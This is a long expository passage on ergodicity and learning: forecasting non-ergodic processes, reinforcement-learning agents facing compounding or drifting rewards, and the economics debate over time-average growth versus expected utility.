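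In the doubling regimes, the average shortfall doesn't converge. If the learner considers only two hypotheses, coins with constant chances of 0.615 and 0.5, the expected evidence favours the first by 27 nats after 1,000 rounds, the second by 28 after 3,000, and the first again by 79 after 7,000. The learner alternates forever between being nearly certain of one and nearly certain of the other.

Shalizi's example is a sequence of 0s and 1s in which the 1s always come in blocks of even length. After a run of 1s, the next symbol's probabilities depend on whether the run's length so far is odd or even, so no fixed length of memory is enough. The hypotheses are Markov chains of every finite memory length. All are false, but those with longer memories come arbitrarily close to the truth, so h* is zero and the forecasts converge. Progress is slow because the memory length his proof allows grows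 only logarithmically with the number of observations and is still below 30 symbols after a million.

Convergence at every step doesn't contradict the results of Bailey and Ryabko, because it requires a prior that suits the process. The prior must not give too much weight to hypotheses that can fit anything, such as Shalizi's example that the record so far will repeat forever.

### Trend or cycle

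The repeating record also gives an argument that a trend can't be distinguished from a long cycle using any finite record. For any record of n rounds, we can construct a process that repeats it endlessly from a random starting point. This process is stationary and ergodic, and has at least a 1/n chance of producing the record exactly. The record's probability under any rival theory is at most one, so it can be at most n times as likely under that theory as under the cycle. The next few rounds will probably rule out this particular cycle, but we can construct a new one from the longer record.

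A cycle chosen before seeing the data works just as well as this one, which a sceptic could say was made to fit afterwards. Suppose the chance of heads falls from 0.7 to 0.4 over 1,000 rounds, climbs back over the next 1,000, and repeats. If the cycle starts at its peak, it gives the first 1,000 tosses the same probability as a permanent decline does, so those tosses can't favour either theory. If it starts at a random point, the process is stationary, and the tosses can favour decline by at most a factor of 2,000, or 7.6 nats. Yet by round 2,000 the chance of heads would be 0.7 under the cycle and 0.1 if the decline continued.

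A learner needs information beyond the record to tell a trend from part of a long cycle. A learner who knows that no cycle lasts more than 200 rounds can conclude that a steady fall over 1,000 rounds is a trend. Knowing the mechanism can help in the same way, as astronomy does with the seasons. A Bayesian can give long cycles a low prior weight, but the conclusion then depends on that choice. Other histories help only if they are at different stages of the cycle, so data from a thousand players who all face the same falling odds can't show whether the fall is a trend or part of a cycle.

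If the odds change slowly, both theories imply nearly the same odds for the next round, so a bettor who relies on a window of recent tosses can ignore the tie between them. The tie does matter to someone planning 1,000 rounds ahead.

### From non-ergodicity to an unknowable future

Paul Davidson, a Post Keynesian economist, argued from the early 1980s that non-ergodicity creates uncertainty about the economic future that no probability calculation can remove. In his view, past data support reliable forecasts only if past averages match future expected values, which happens only in ergodic processes. He held that important economic processes are non-ergodic, partly because people's decisions change the economy itself. This would mean that past data can't provide reliable knowledge of the economy's future.

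The link between ergodicity and forecasting is weak. The hidden-bias game is non-ergodic, but a learner can soon tell from the tosses which coin the dealer is using, and from then on the past is an excellent guide. More generally, Györfi and colleagues note that ergodicity is not vital for predicting a stationary process, because a single history follows only one ergodic component and the learner never has to predict the others. Ergodicity also doesn't guarantee that the observed history is long enough to learn from. The 2,000-round cycle with a random start is ergodic, but a learner who sees only its falling half could easily mistake the fall for a permanent decline.

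Rod O'Donnell, another scholar of Keynes, criticised Davidson's approach and traced uncertainty to the limits of human knowledge and abilities. The trend-or-cycle argument supports this view, because the learner doesn't know which process it faces, even though both processes might be perfectly regular.

Davidson's conclusion might still be true for a different reason. A new technology or a financial crisis can cause events that nobody had thought to list. A prior that leaves out these events violates Blackwell and Dubins's condition, and a process that keeps producing them can violate Hanneke's. The strength of this argument from novelty depends on how much of the future is new.

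Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, use non-ergodicity to argue that machines will never match the general intelligence of human beings. Their reasoning has three premises:

1. Good results on training data guarantee good results later only if both sets of data come from the same fixed distribution.
2. Human intelligence and its environment are complex systems, which behave non-ergodically.
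3. When the process that generates the data is non-ergodic, the later distribution differs from the training distribution.

They conclude that nobody can adequately sample the behaviour that human intelligence generates, so machines can't learn it.

The third premise confuses non-ergodicity with a mismatch between training data and later data. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate non-ergodicity with Peters's compounding coin, but every toss of that coin has the same distribution, so anyone can learn the odds. They say that the example doesn't generalise to real complex systems, yet it satisfies their definition. The mismatch can also arise in an ergodic process. If wet and dry years come in long runs, the data in a dry run will differ from the data used to train a model during the previous wet one.

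The first premise is correct about the standard guarantee, but other guarantees exist. Hanneke's condition allows the mix of inputs to keep changing forever, as long as the rule stays fixed and the novelty runs out. Landgrebe and Smith doubt that complex systems follow any stable rule. If the rule drifts, a learner's losses depend on how fast it drifts, as with the regret bounds for changing odds. Non-ergodicity alone doesn't prove that learning is impossible. To prove that, Landgrebe and Smith would need to show that the relevant environments change too quickly, or stay too novel, for any learner.

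Landgrebe and Smith also hold that human brains respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation". But Hanneke's negative results apply to every method that turns past observations and random choices into predictions, whether in a computer or a brain. If no such method could work in an environment, people would fail there too. If people cope because evolution has given them suitable assumptions, then the environment has some learnable structure, and the question is whether machines can acquire similar assumptions. Landgrebe and Smith also argue that machines can't, because the equations and initial conditions for a brain are difficult to obtain, but that argument doesn't depend on ergodicity.

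Part of their case can be tested. They expect machines to fail evaluations built from constantly renewed data, though they acknowledge that models have made measurable but smaller gains on tests designed to keep the answers out of training data.

The positive theorems guarantee success only in the limit, which is a serious weakness. Suppose there are a million equally likely inputs, each with an unrelated yes-or-no answer, and each round draws one independently. This process is stationary and ergodic and meets all the conditions for learning. Yet after 100,000 rounds, the learner has seen fewer than 10% of the inputs and still gets about 45% of its predictions wrong. Reducing the error rate to 1% takes almost four million rounds.

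## Reinforcement learning agents and non-ergodic rewards

In reinforcement learning, a software agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. It then receives a numerical reward, and the environment moves to a new state. The agent's policy is the rule that turns states into actions. Training adjusts the policy to maximise the expected sum of rewards over a run. If rewards compound, as in the coin toss, a policy can have a high expected sum and still ruin almost every agent that follows it.

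### When rewards are ergodic

In their tutorial, Baumann and colleagues apply ergodicity to the rewards themselves. A reward process is ergodic if, at every time step, the average reward over infinitely many runs equals, with probability one, the average over one infinitely long run. The expected reward must therefore be the same at every step, which rules out most agents that start in an unusual state. Asymptotic reward ergodicity is a weaker condition that requires only that the expected reward approach the long-run average as time passes.

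Once the policy is fixed, the states form a Markov chain, and two theorems give conditions on that chain. Both theorems assume finitely many states, constant transition probabilities, and rewards that depend only on the current action and transition.

1. Rewards are ergodic if the chain can get from any state to any other, doesn't move in a fixed cycle, and starts from its stationary distribution.
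2. Rewards are asymptotically ergodic from any starting state if the chain has no fixed cycle and always ends up in the same closed group of states.

In both cases, the average reward along one run converges to the expected reward under the stationary distribution. If the run starts from that distribution, the expected reward at each step equals this value; otherwise it differs by an error that shrinks geometrically.

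The first theorem is right, although an earlier paper with the same lead author contradicts it. In *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023) consider an agent that moves between two states with probability one half, earning +1 in one and −1 in the other. They call these rewards non-ergodic because the variance of their sum grows without limit. But the standard deviation of the sum grows only like the square root of the number of steps, so the average reward per step still converges to its expected value of zero, which makes the example ergodic.

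The definitions also require more than a long-run growth rate. The seasonal coin has one, but its expected log growth never converges, so it fails even the asymptotic definition.

### Compounding, ruin and drift

Rewards can be non-ergodic for several reasons, which require different remedies. In the coin toss, each reward is a percentage of the agent's accumulated wealth, so it depends on earlier rewards as well as the current toss. Including wealth in the state removes this dependence, but the states then never settle into a stationary distribution because the range of possible wealth keeps widening.

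Irreversible states cause a different problem. In the tutorial's example, a delivery robot earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but carries a 1% chance per trip that someone in a crowd destroys the robot. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip and the safe route 80, but a robot that always takes the direct route will eventually be destroyed and earn nothing more.

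Over a long enough horizon, the expected sum of rewards favors the safe route, although the tutorial presents this example as a failure of the expected value. After n trips, the expected total on the direct route is 8,910 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ), which is less than the safe route's 80n from the 23rd trip onwards. If the robots have equal time instead of equal numbers of trips, the safe route has the higher expected total after about 1,900 steps. Many agents discount future rewards, and one that discounts by less than about 8% per trip would also choose the safe route. The error comes from judging a permanent loss by the average for a single trip. By the second theorem, rewards on the direct route are asymptotically ergodic, since their time and ensemble averages both go to zero.

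A longer horizon doesn't help with compounding, because staking everything maximises expected wealth over any number of tosses.

The third cause is drift in the transition probabilities, which both theorems exclude. Drift can come from the environment or from other agents. When several agents learn at once, each one's policy is part of the others' environment, so the same action can earn different rewards as the other agents learn. An environment may also seem to drift because it is too complex for the agent to model.

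Baumann and colleagues add a case that resembles the dealer's hidden choice of coin. A robot might be deployed in a small town or a big city, each with different risks. A policy that maximises the average over both may be wrong for either, so the robot needs to learn which one it is in.

### A standard algorithm on the coin toss

To test whether an agent trained on samples would fall into the trap, Baumann and colleagues trained one in their 2023 paper with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular training algorithm, using its default settings. The agent started with 100 units and chose what fraction to stake on each toss. After 100,000 training episodes, they ran the policy 100 times for 1,000 tosses each. They then repeated the experiment with two other training rewards: the change in the logarithm of wealth, and the change in a transformation learned from data.

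| Reward used in training | Median final wealth | Mean final wealth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change in wealth | 0.00025 | 115 |
| Change in log wealth | 5,645 | 15,883 |
| Change in learned transformation | 17,517 | 956,884 |

The agent trained on raw rewards lost nearly everything in the median run. A few of its training episodes had probably produced enormous winnings, which made risky stakes look valuable. Over a million runs of this policy, the mean rose to about 48,000, more than the log-trained agent's mean over 100 runs. Staking everything would have an expected final wealth of about 1.5 × 10²³, but no one could run enough simulations to observe that average.

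The other two agents made money but did not find the growth-optimal stake of 25%, which gives a median of about 49,800. The log-trained agent's results are close to those of a constant 10% stake, so it probably bet too little. The higher figures for the learned transformation don't show that it is better than the logarithm, because results varied between training runs and some agents got stuck at a stake of zero.

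### Why average-reward methods fail too

Some reinforcement learning methods maximise the average reward per step over an unlimited time instead of a sum. This sounds like a time average, but the usual definition is

J = limit of (1/T) × E[r(1) + r(2) + … + r(T)] as T grows,

where r(t) is the reward at step t. The expectation comes before the limit. If an agent with one unit of wealth stakes a fraction f on every toss, the expected sum is (1 + 0.05f)ᵀ − 1. Divided by T, it still grows without bound, and it grows fastest at f = 1. Both papers therefore conclude that average-reward learning doesn't solve the problem.

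Dropping the expectation wouldn't be enough either. With any constant stake between 0 and 50%, wealth grows exponentially in the long run, so the average reward along one history goes to infinity and can't be used to choose between, say, a 25% stake and a 40% one. The agent has to compare growth rates, which requires a different reward as well as a different order of limits.

### Learning the transformation from data

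For the coin toss, the right transformation is the logarithm. In an unfamiliar environment the right transformation is unknown, so the 2023 paper estimates a transformation h from the total reward collected so far, R(t), in one recorded run. For the coin toss, R(t) is wealth.

1. Square each change, R(t + 1) − R(t), and take the logarithm.
2. Plot the results against R(t) and fit a smooth curve. This estimates the typical squared change, v(u), when the total is u.
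3. Build h so that its slope at u is 1/√v(u). It then rises slowly where changes tend to be large.
4. Train the agent on h(R(t + 1)) − h(R(t)) instead of the raw reward.

When an agent stakes everything on the coin, the change is +0.5u or −0.4u, so v(u) is proportional to u². The slope of h is then proportional to 1/u, so h is a multiple of the logarithm, which is the correct transformation. The method finds it without being given the rules of the game.

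The method makes the size of the fluctuations constant. This is weaker than making the transformed rewards ergodic, because their mean could still change or they could depend on one another. The paper describes the method as an approximation.

Baumann and colleagues also combined the method with REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that updates its policy after each complete episode. They compared it with ordinary REINFORCE on two standard simulations, with five runs of each. In cart-pole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. They trained the agent with a pole of length 0.5 and episodes of 100 steps, then tested it with a pole of length 1 and 200 steps. The transformed version came somewhat closer to the maximum reward of 200 than the ordinary one. In reacher, a jointed arm must move its tip to a target. After training, they lengthened one link from 1 to 1.5. The transformed version still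 worked, while the ordinary one scored close to the minimum.

These tests measure robustness to a changed body, not long-run growth. Rewards in the reacher task don't compound, so the benefit may have another source. The paper suggests that transformed rewards should be easier for gradient-based training to optimise.

The method needs a recorded run before it can compute a reward, so it suits algorithms that learn from whole episodes. It also uses only the total reward, although the right transformation might depend on the state and action. A fixed transformation can be worse. The exponential transformation common in risk-sensitive learning suits rewards whose total grows logarithmically with time, and on the coin toss, an agent trained with its risk-averse version learned to stake nothing.

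### A geometric mean over a sliding window

Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Beyond expected value*, keep the ordinary rewards and add a growth term to the objective:

(1 − λ) × expected discounted reward + λ × time-average growth rate,

where λ is between 0 and 1. To estimate the growth rate, they add up the last N rewards and take the Nth root of the size of the sum, keeping its sign. The algorithm then blends this estimate into multi-step Q-learning, a method that learns a value for each action in each state from several rewards at a time.

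Taking the Nth root makes sense when wealth compounds at a positive rate and N is large, because the sum of rewards is then nearly equal to final wealth and its Nth root approaches the growth factor per round. Over a short window, the estimate also depends on the agent's starting wealth. For example, a 10% gain over two rounds gives an estimate of about 3.2 if the agent starts with 100 and 10 if it starts with 1,000, although the growth rate is the same.

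Even so, the root discourages very large bets. For an agent with one unit of wealth and N = 2, the average score over the four possible pairs of tosses is highest at a stake of about 32%. That is more than the growth-optimal 25%, but wealth still grows at 0.0057 nats per round, compared with 0.0062 at the optimum. This fits the tutorial's report that an agent with λ = 1 learned a winning strategy.

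Sheng and Baumann compared the method with the same Q-learning algorithm at λ = 0, with all other settings equal. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, they used N = 2, and every nonzero λ they tried improved on the baseline. In cart-pole, they used N = 5, with a reward of +1 for each step upright and −1 for a fall, and most values of λ helped. The median and mean rewards over 100 test episodes both rose. However, rewards don't compound in either simulation, so these results are weak evidence that the algorithm estimates growth.

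The theory assumes a chain that can reach every state, has no fixed cycle and allows some ergodicity transformation. If wealth follows geometric Brownian motion with a different drift μ and volatility σ in each state, the theory gives a long-run growth rate equal to the average of μ − σ²/2, weighted by the time spent in each state. Users have to tune λ and N, and the algorithm handles only a finite set of actions.

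### Training over repeated rounds

In *Model-Agnostic Solutions for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Non-Ergodic Contexts*, Verbruggen, Vanhoyweghen and Ginis (2026) change the training rather than the reward. The agent plays several rounds in each episode and carries its wealth from round to round, so it experiences compounding directly.

In Verbruggen and colleagues' first game, a safe action multiplies wealth by 1.2. A risky one multiplies it by 0.5 with probability p and by 2 otherwise. An agent that maximises expected wealth should switch to the safe action when p reaches 0.53, and one that maximises growth should switch at 0.37. At p = 0.45, the risky action has a mean factor of 1.325 but a typical factor of 1.07. The team trained 40 small neural networks for each setting, each for 10,000 episodes. The networks switched near 0.53 with one round per episode, but the switching point moved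 towards 0.37 with more rounds.

In the second game, the agent chooses what fraction of its wealth to put into an investment that either triples or shrinks to a fifth. When both outcomes are equally likely, investing 100% maximizes expected wealth, while investing 37.5% maximizes the time-average growth rate. In each training episode, the agent chose one fraction and kept it for 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 rounds. With single-round episodes, it learned to invest all or nothing, while with longer episodes it learned fractions close to the growth-optimal ones.

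The reward in this second game was still the change in wealth over the episode, and its expected value is highest when the agent invests 100% of its wealth, however many rounds it plays. Playing repeated rounds leads the agent to a good policy because it rarely sees the histories that contribute most to the expected reward, and so estimates that reward poorly. With 20 rounds at even odds, about 64% of the expected wealth from investing everything comes from histories with at least 19 wins, which occur about once in 50,000 episodes. Each agent trained for 100,000 episodes. With enough data to estimate the expected reward accurately, the agent would go back to investing everything.

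Verbruggen and colleagues partly recognise this, explaining that typical outcomes dominate what an agent experiences. But it means that the method's success depends on the number of episodes and rounds and on how the algorithm averages them, and that the method is less general than the title suggests. In a separate test, one agent trained across the whole range of winning probabilities, with a new probability drawn for each episode. It needed more episodes and longer games, and its training was harder to stabilise. According to the tutorial, the approach also requires learning how states change over time, which is difficult in complex environments.

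### What drift would do to the remedies

The environment stayed fixed during each run in all of these coin-toss, investment and simulation tests. In the cart-pole and reacher tests, it changed once, between training and testing. In the investment test with varying odds, the odds changed between episodes. How well the remedies cope with drift has therefore only been calculated so far, not tested.

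A learned transformation can remain correct when the odds change. If heads becomes less likely but the payoffs stay the same, changes in wealth are still proportional to wealth, so the logarithm is still the right transformation. However, the policy trained with it may no longer be right. If the chance of heads falls to 0.4, the agent should stop betting, because continuing to stake 25% of its wealth reduces its log wealth by an average of 0.016 nats per round.

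Drifting payoffs are more dangerous because one recorded run can't separate the effect of wealth from the effect of time. Suppose an agent's wealth rises from 100 to 1,000 while its typical swing falls from 45% to 4.5%. The typical change stays at 45 units. The curve fitted to the size of changes against wealth would be flat and the resulting transformation linear, so the agent would go back to maximising expected wealth, even though its wealth compounds in every round.

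For the geometric-mean method, a window of two or five rewards is too short to mix many regimes, but also too short to measure growth reliably. Over five tosses with everything staked, the standard error of the measured rate is 0.20 nats, about four times the rate itself. The algorithm therefore has to average over many windows, and it stores that average in its action values. If each update moves a value 1% of the way towards the latest result, the value reflects roughly the last 200 visits to that state. Values for rarely visited states can therefore date from regimes that ended long ago. Choosing how much past data to retain involves the same trade-off as choosing a bettor's window, but here the learning rate matters more than N.

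Repeated-round training needs episodes long enough for lucky histories to become rare. When everything is staked, the average wealth of 100,000 independent histories keeps up with expected wealth for about 25 rounds in the investment game at even odds, and for about 120 in the coin toss. The agents learned from shorter episodes than this, probably because their updates give the most weight to recent experience. Still, gentler games should require longer episodes. If the odds change every 50 rounds, a long episode will span several regimes, and an agent that holds one stake throughout will learn a compromise between them. With short episodes, it may return to maximising expected wealth.

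*In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) surveys agents that adapt without further training. These agents keep their parameters fixed and adjust to a record of recent states, actions and rewards. After a change, part of that record is out of date, but it can become useful again if the old regime returns, whereas a sliding window would have discarded it. Run and Ding argue that a high average reward doesn't prove that an agent has adapted. They recommend measuring how fast it recovers after a change, its dynamic regret and how much stale information misleads it. The three remedies would need similar tests.

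### Average-reward learning in changing environments

Another line of research deals with drift but leaves compounding aside. Pranay (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Environments*, presents an average-reward algorithm for environments whose rewards and transition probabilities both change. At each step it does three things:

1. It updates a running estimate of the average reward.
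2. A "critic" updates its estimate of how much better or worse than average each action is in each state.
3. An "actor" multiplies the probability of each action by an exponential function of the critic's estimate, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

The third step resembles the weight updates in fixed share. An action that has done badly may have almost no chance of being chosen again, so the algorithm also restarts at regular intervals, giving all actions equal probability.

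Here the benchmark for dynamic regret is the best average reward available in each step's environment, and the variation budget Δ covers changes in both rewards and transition probabilities. With S states, A actions and T steps, Pranay and his co-authors prove that regret is at most of order

√(SA) × Δ^(1/6) × T^(5/6),

ignoring logarithmic factors. He describes this as the first such bound for a method of this type in the average-reward setting. Regret per step is thus of order (Δ/T)^(1/6). The known lower bound has an exponent of 1/3, so a better algorithm might do much more with slow drift. To reduce the guaranteed loss per step tenfold, drift has to become a million times slower under the proven bound, compared with a thousand times under the lower one.

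For a million steps with Δ = 100, the algorithm would restart about 464 times, or once every 2,150 steps. With 10 states and two actions, the bound is about 0.96 per step before constants and logarithms, which guarantees almost nothing if rewards range from 0 to 1. Pranay attributes the gap between the bounds to slack in the analysis. He also reports a version that doesn't need to know Δ. He leaves open how well the algorithm performs in practice and what happens when an agent's own actions change the environment, as a large trader's do.

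The proof assumes that the states approach a stationary distribution at a common geometric rate in every environment and under every policy the agent might use. The delivery robot example violates this assumption. On the safe route, a working robot keeps working and a destroyed one stays destroyed, so the effect of the starting state never fades. Compounding wealth also violates the assumption, because it has no stationary distribution.

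If the agent's reward is the log growth of each round, the coin toss becomes an ordinary average-reward problem, and drifting odds become a kind of change the algorithm can track. The two lines of research could therefore be combined, with a transformation to handle compounding and restarts to handle drift. If the transformation is learned, each restart would have to refit both it and the policy, which would leave less data for each.

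*Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a similar variation budget, but divides experience into episodes of fixed length and defines regret as the sum of the shortfalls in each episode. This suits tasks that start afresh each time, but is less suitable for an investor or a robot whose losses carry over.

### Agents that never stop learning

In *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Bowling and Elelimy (2025) argue that changing environments require new foundations. They object to four standard ones: Markov decision processes (which model states, actions and transitions), the search for an optimal policy, the expected sum of rewards as the main measure of success, and benchmarks divided into episodes. They argue that these support one another, which makes them hard to replace one at a time. Their objection to the expected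 sum overlaps with that of Baumann and colleagues, but their concern is continual learning, so taking logarithms wouldn't answer their objection.

*Position* (2026), which argues that deployed agents should keep learning, adopts Abel and colleagues' definition of a continual reinforcement learning problem as one in which "the best agents never stop learning". The paper describes the agent's experience as a single growing history instead of a set of states it can revisit, so the agent can't go back and try something else. An agent whose wealth compounds likewise can't go back after a large loss.

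Continual learning doesn't require a non-ergodic world, however. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) argues that continual learning is compatible with assumptions similar to ergodicity. Under Abel and colleagues' definitions, an agent stops learning when it settles permanently on one behaviour from a given set. On the repeating coin, the log-optimal bettor switches between two stakes forever, although the process is stationary and ergodic. This bettor never stops learning if the set contains only constant stakes, but has stopped if the set includes the switching rule as a single behaviour. Whether an agent counts as a continual learner therefore depends on how its designers describe its options, as well as on the environment.

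## Whether time-average growth should guide choice

Training an agent on log growth makes sense if its designers want growth. But economists have argued for more than half a century about whether a person ought to want it.

Their standard account of choice under risk is expected utility theory. It gives each level of wealth w a number, its utility, and tells a person to choose the option with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. A common family of utility functions is

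u(w) = w^(1−η) / (1 − η),

with ln w taking over at η = 1. The number η measures risk aversion. At η = 0 utility is a straight line and only average wealth counts. At η = ½ it is proportional to the square root of wealth, and at η = 2 it is −1/w. People may have any η they like, and the theory calls none of them irrational.

### The argument from one history

Peters and Gell-Mann object that an expected value is, by definition, an average over infinitely many copies of a situation, while a person lives through only one. They think such an average could still matter if the person belongs to a large group that shares its resources, or if the quantity is ergodic, so that its expected value equals its average over time for one person. They set the first case aside because decision theory is about individuals. Wealth is not ergodic, since no reasonable model makes it stationary. They therefore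 propose to define rationality as maximising the time-average growth of wealth.

To apply this, a person has to know the wealth dynamics, the rule by which one round's result carries over to the next. If gains and losses add, as with fixed stakes on the coin, the person should maximise the expected change in wealth, as Christiaan Huygens recommended in the seventeenth century. If they multiply, as with compounding stakes, the person should maximise the expected change in log wealth, a criterion Peters and Gell-Mann trace to Laplace. An economist observing these choices would infer η = 0 in the first case and η = 1 in the second, although the person has no utility function. Peters and Gell-Mann consider multiplication more realistic because addition would give a millionaire and a pauper the same chance of gaining $10,000.

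Peters and Adamou (2026), in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, extend the mapping to other dynamics. They model a person who prefers one wealth process to another if the probability that it leaves them richer approaches one over time. Any increasing function v of wealth preserves that comparison, so they choose v to be the ergodicity transformation. Someone who maximises the expected change in v behaves exactly like an expected-utility maximiser whose utility function is v. The mapping requires the long-run rate of change of v to exist and equal its expected value.

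The mapping also works backwards, from a utility function to the dynamics that suit it. Square-root utility, for example, suits a game in which the square root of wealth rises by 1 on heads and falls by 0.8 on tails. A player with 100 would end up with 121 or about 85, and a player with 10,000 would end up with 10,201 or about 9,841. The swings grow with wealth, but more slowly than in the coin toss. On this view, people differ in their appetite for risk largely because their circumstances differ.

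### Ending ahead and being better off

Samuelson (1971), in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing*, denied that a long horizon makes growth maximisation right for everyone. He accepted the mathematics, and in *Why we should not make mean log of wealth big* (1979) he conceded that someone who maximises mean log wealth will almost certainly have more wealth than he does in the end, but he saw no reason to give up his own tastes for risk because of it.

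The coin with factors 1.5 and 0.6 illustrates his point. A player with log utility stakes 25% of their wealth each round. For a player with square-root utility, the best stake f satisfies 0.5/√(1 + 0.5f) = 0.4/√(1 − 0.4f), which gives f = 50%, the stake at which the time-average growth rate is zero. The last two columns of the table show the certain wealth, as a multiple of the starting stake, that the square-root player would accept in exchange for each plan.

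| Rounds | Chance that the 25% player is richer | Value of staking 25% | Value of staking 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 62% | 1.10 | 1.13 |
| 100 | 69% | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 96% | 11,000 | 248,000 |
| 5,000 | 99.996% | 2 × 10²⁰ | 9 × 10²⁶ |

As the game gets longer, the 25% player becomes almost certain to finish ahead. After 1,000 rounds, the median result is about 500 times the starting stake at 25% and no gain at 50%. The square-root player still prefers 50% over any finite horizon, and that preference gets stronger with more rounds.

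Eden, Larry Samuelson and Steiner (2025), in *The Importance of Unlikely Events*, explain where the preference comes from. Over a long horizon, expected utility depends almost entirely on histories with one particular frequency of good and bad rounds, and unless utility is logarithmic, that frequency is not the typical one. The investor therefore bets like a log-utility investor who has the wrong odds. For the square-root player, the frequency is five heads in nine tosses, and the 50% stake is the Kelly stake for a coin with a 5/9 chance of heads. In runs of 1,000 tosses, a fair coin comes up heads at least that often only about once in 4,500 runs. A player with η = 2 stakes about 12.5%, as if the chance of heads were 47%.

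Eden and colleagues draw the odd conclusion that an investor of this type would not give up any fixed fraction of their growth rate for a perfect forecast of how often heads will come up. The investor's stake already reflects the only frequency that matters to them.

Defenders of time-average growth can reply that the square-root player accepts worse results in nearly every history they might live through in exchange for better results in a few that they almost certainly won't. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, notes that log-optimal betting maximises median wealth and minimises the time needed to reach a large goal, but requires extremely large bets when a short-term opportunity looks very good. Many people would find the advantages persuasive. But favouring a high median over a high average is still a preference, and Samuelson's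 point was that no such preference follows from the mathematics.

Peters and Adamou make the stronger claim that people who maximise expected utility are guaranteed to lose utility over time unless their utility function is the ergodicity transformation. Read literally, this is false. The player with η = 2 isn't using the ergodicity transformation, yet their wealth grows at 0.0047 nats per round, compared with the log-optimal player's 0.0062, the highest possible rate.

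Samuelson, or at least his readers, also overstated his result. In a 1963 essay, *Risk and Uncertainty*, he argued that someone who would refuse a single bet should also refuse a long series of them. His theorem applies only to people who would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth they might reach along the way. Ross (1999) showed that accepting a long series of good bets is consistent with expected utility, and quite common.

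### Whether expected utility assumes ergodicity

Peters and his collaborators also argue that economists who use expected values tacitly assume ergodicity. Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem*, reply that expected utility involves no assumption about time. It ranks probability distributions, even for one person making one decision, and doesn't require anyone to receive the average. Frank Ramsey, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and Leonard Savage each justified the theory without appealing to averages over time or people.

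This reply is correct, and it also weakens the idea that people need a new utility function for each kind of dynamics. Someone with $100,000 and log utility of total wealth would accept a fair coin toss for a gain of $50 or a loss of $40, because the logarithm is nearly a straight line over such small amounts. They would refuse a toss that could increase their total wealth by 50% or reduce it by 40%. The same utility function makes them look risk-neutral in the first case and cautious in the second.

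Doctor and colleagues add a counterexample to choosing by time-average growth, in which a person starts with $10,000. Process A divides wealth by 1,000 every round. Process B multiplies it by 10 with probability 0.9999, and otherwise divides it by 10 to the power 200,000. The expected change in base-10 log wealth per round is −3 for A and about −19 for B, so the growth criterion favours A. But after three rounds, A leaves a thousandth of a cent, while B leaves $10 million with a probability of 99.97%.

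A growth theorist can answer that three rounds are not a long run. After about 6,900 rounds, B's disaster has probably occurred, leaving the player who chose A ahead, because the disaster outweighs 200,000 good rounds. This answer limits the criterion to long sequences, so its users need a rule for how long is long enough. Peters and Gell-Mann partly accept this limitation. They say their methods give little insight into one-off gambles, such as a coin toss after which the player drops dead, though they regard such cases as unusual. Doctor and colleagues also point out that people spend money along the way, for instance while raising children, so final wealth is rarely all that matters.

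Peters and Adamou have a better argument, which is that the growth criterion is easier to test than expected utility theory. Expected utility theory leaves the utility function open, so economists can fit it to almost any choices after the fact. The growth criterion fixes the function in advance, given the dynamics, so experiments can prove it wrong. This is an advantage in a theory of how people behave, but it matters less in a theory of how they should behave.

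### How much uncertainty is left

Peters and others have built a programme called ergodicity economics on these ideas. Ford and Kay (2023), in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, describe it as traditional growth optimisation with a new metaphysical justification. They argue that growth-optimal choice is always incompatible with expected utility theory, and that any general theory of decisions under uncertainty has to include psychology.

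One source of incompatibility is that a gift multiplying wealth by ten has no effect on the long-run growth rate but raises utility under every increasing utility function.

In *Reply to “The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty”*, Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues (2023) take Ford and Kay to mean that the theory works only where no measurable uncertainty remains. They agree that its results would be trivial in that case, but respond that uncertainty is large where their model operates, and that its predictions differ from those of expected utility in recent experiments.

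Each side has a point. In the coin toss, luck can still change a player's wealth by a factor of millions after their growth rate has become fairly predictable, so uncertainty remains large, as Hulme and colleagues maintain. But the growth criterion uses only the rate, or the near-certainty of ending ahead. Someone who cares how much they end up with still has to decide how to weigh the remaining uncertainty, and that decision depends on psychology, or at least on a preference.

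Baumann and colleagues see an advantage in leaving psychology out, because the growth principle then also applies to machines without a psyche. But a machine's designers still have to choose its objective.

### Where the logarithm comes from

A simpler complaint, common on internet forums, is that the results come entirely from the logarithm and ergodicity adds nothing. According to the post *Kelly isn't about logarithmic utility*, Peters promises to remove the arbitrary choice of a utility function but then makes the same choice by looking at growth rates, since taking a ratio is a disguised way of taking a logarithm. Peters had already acknowledged the equivalence with Bernoulli's log utility in *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox*.

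The choice isn't arbitrary once the dynamics are given. Peters and Adamou's criterion of almost certainly ending up richer doesn't mention ratios or logarithms, yet it leads to the log-optimal stake for the compounding coin. It does assume that the near-certain outcome matters and the rare ones don't, which is what Samuelson objected to. The forum version of his objection is weaker because it targets the logarithm instead.

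Infinitely many quantities are ergodic, so another version of the complaint is that ergodicity can't single one out. The complaint holds for quantities in general, since the growth factor is ergodic, and so are its square and a variable that equals 1 for heads and 0 for tails. But a transformation of wealth, v(w), has to meet a stricter test. Its change on heads, v(1.5w) − v(w), and its change on tails, v(0.6w) − v(w), must each be the same at every level of wealth. Because no combination of heads and tails returns wealth exactly to where it began, the only continuous functions that meet this test are multiples of ln w, plus a constant.

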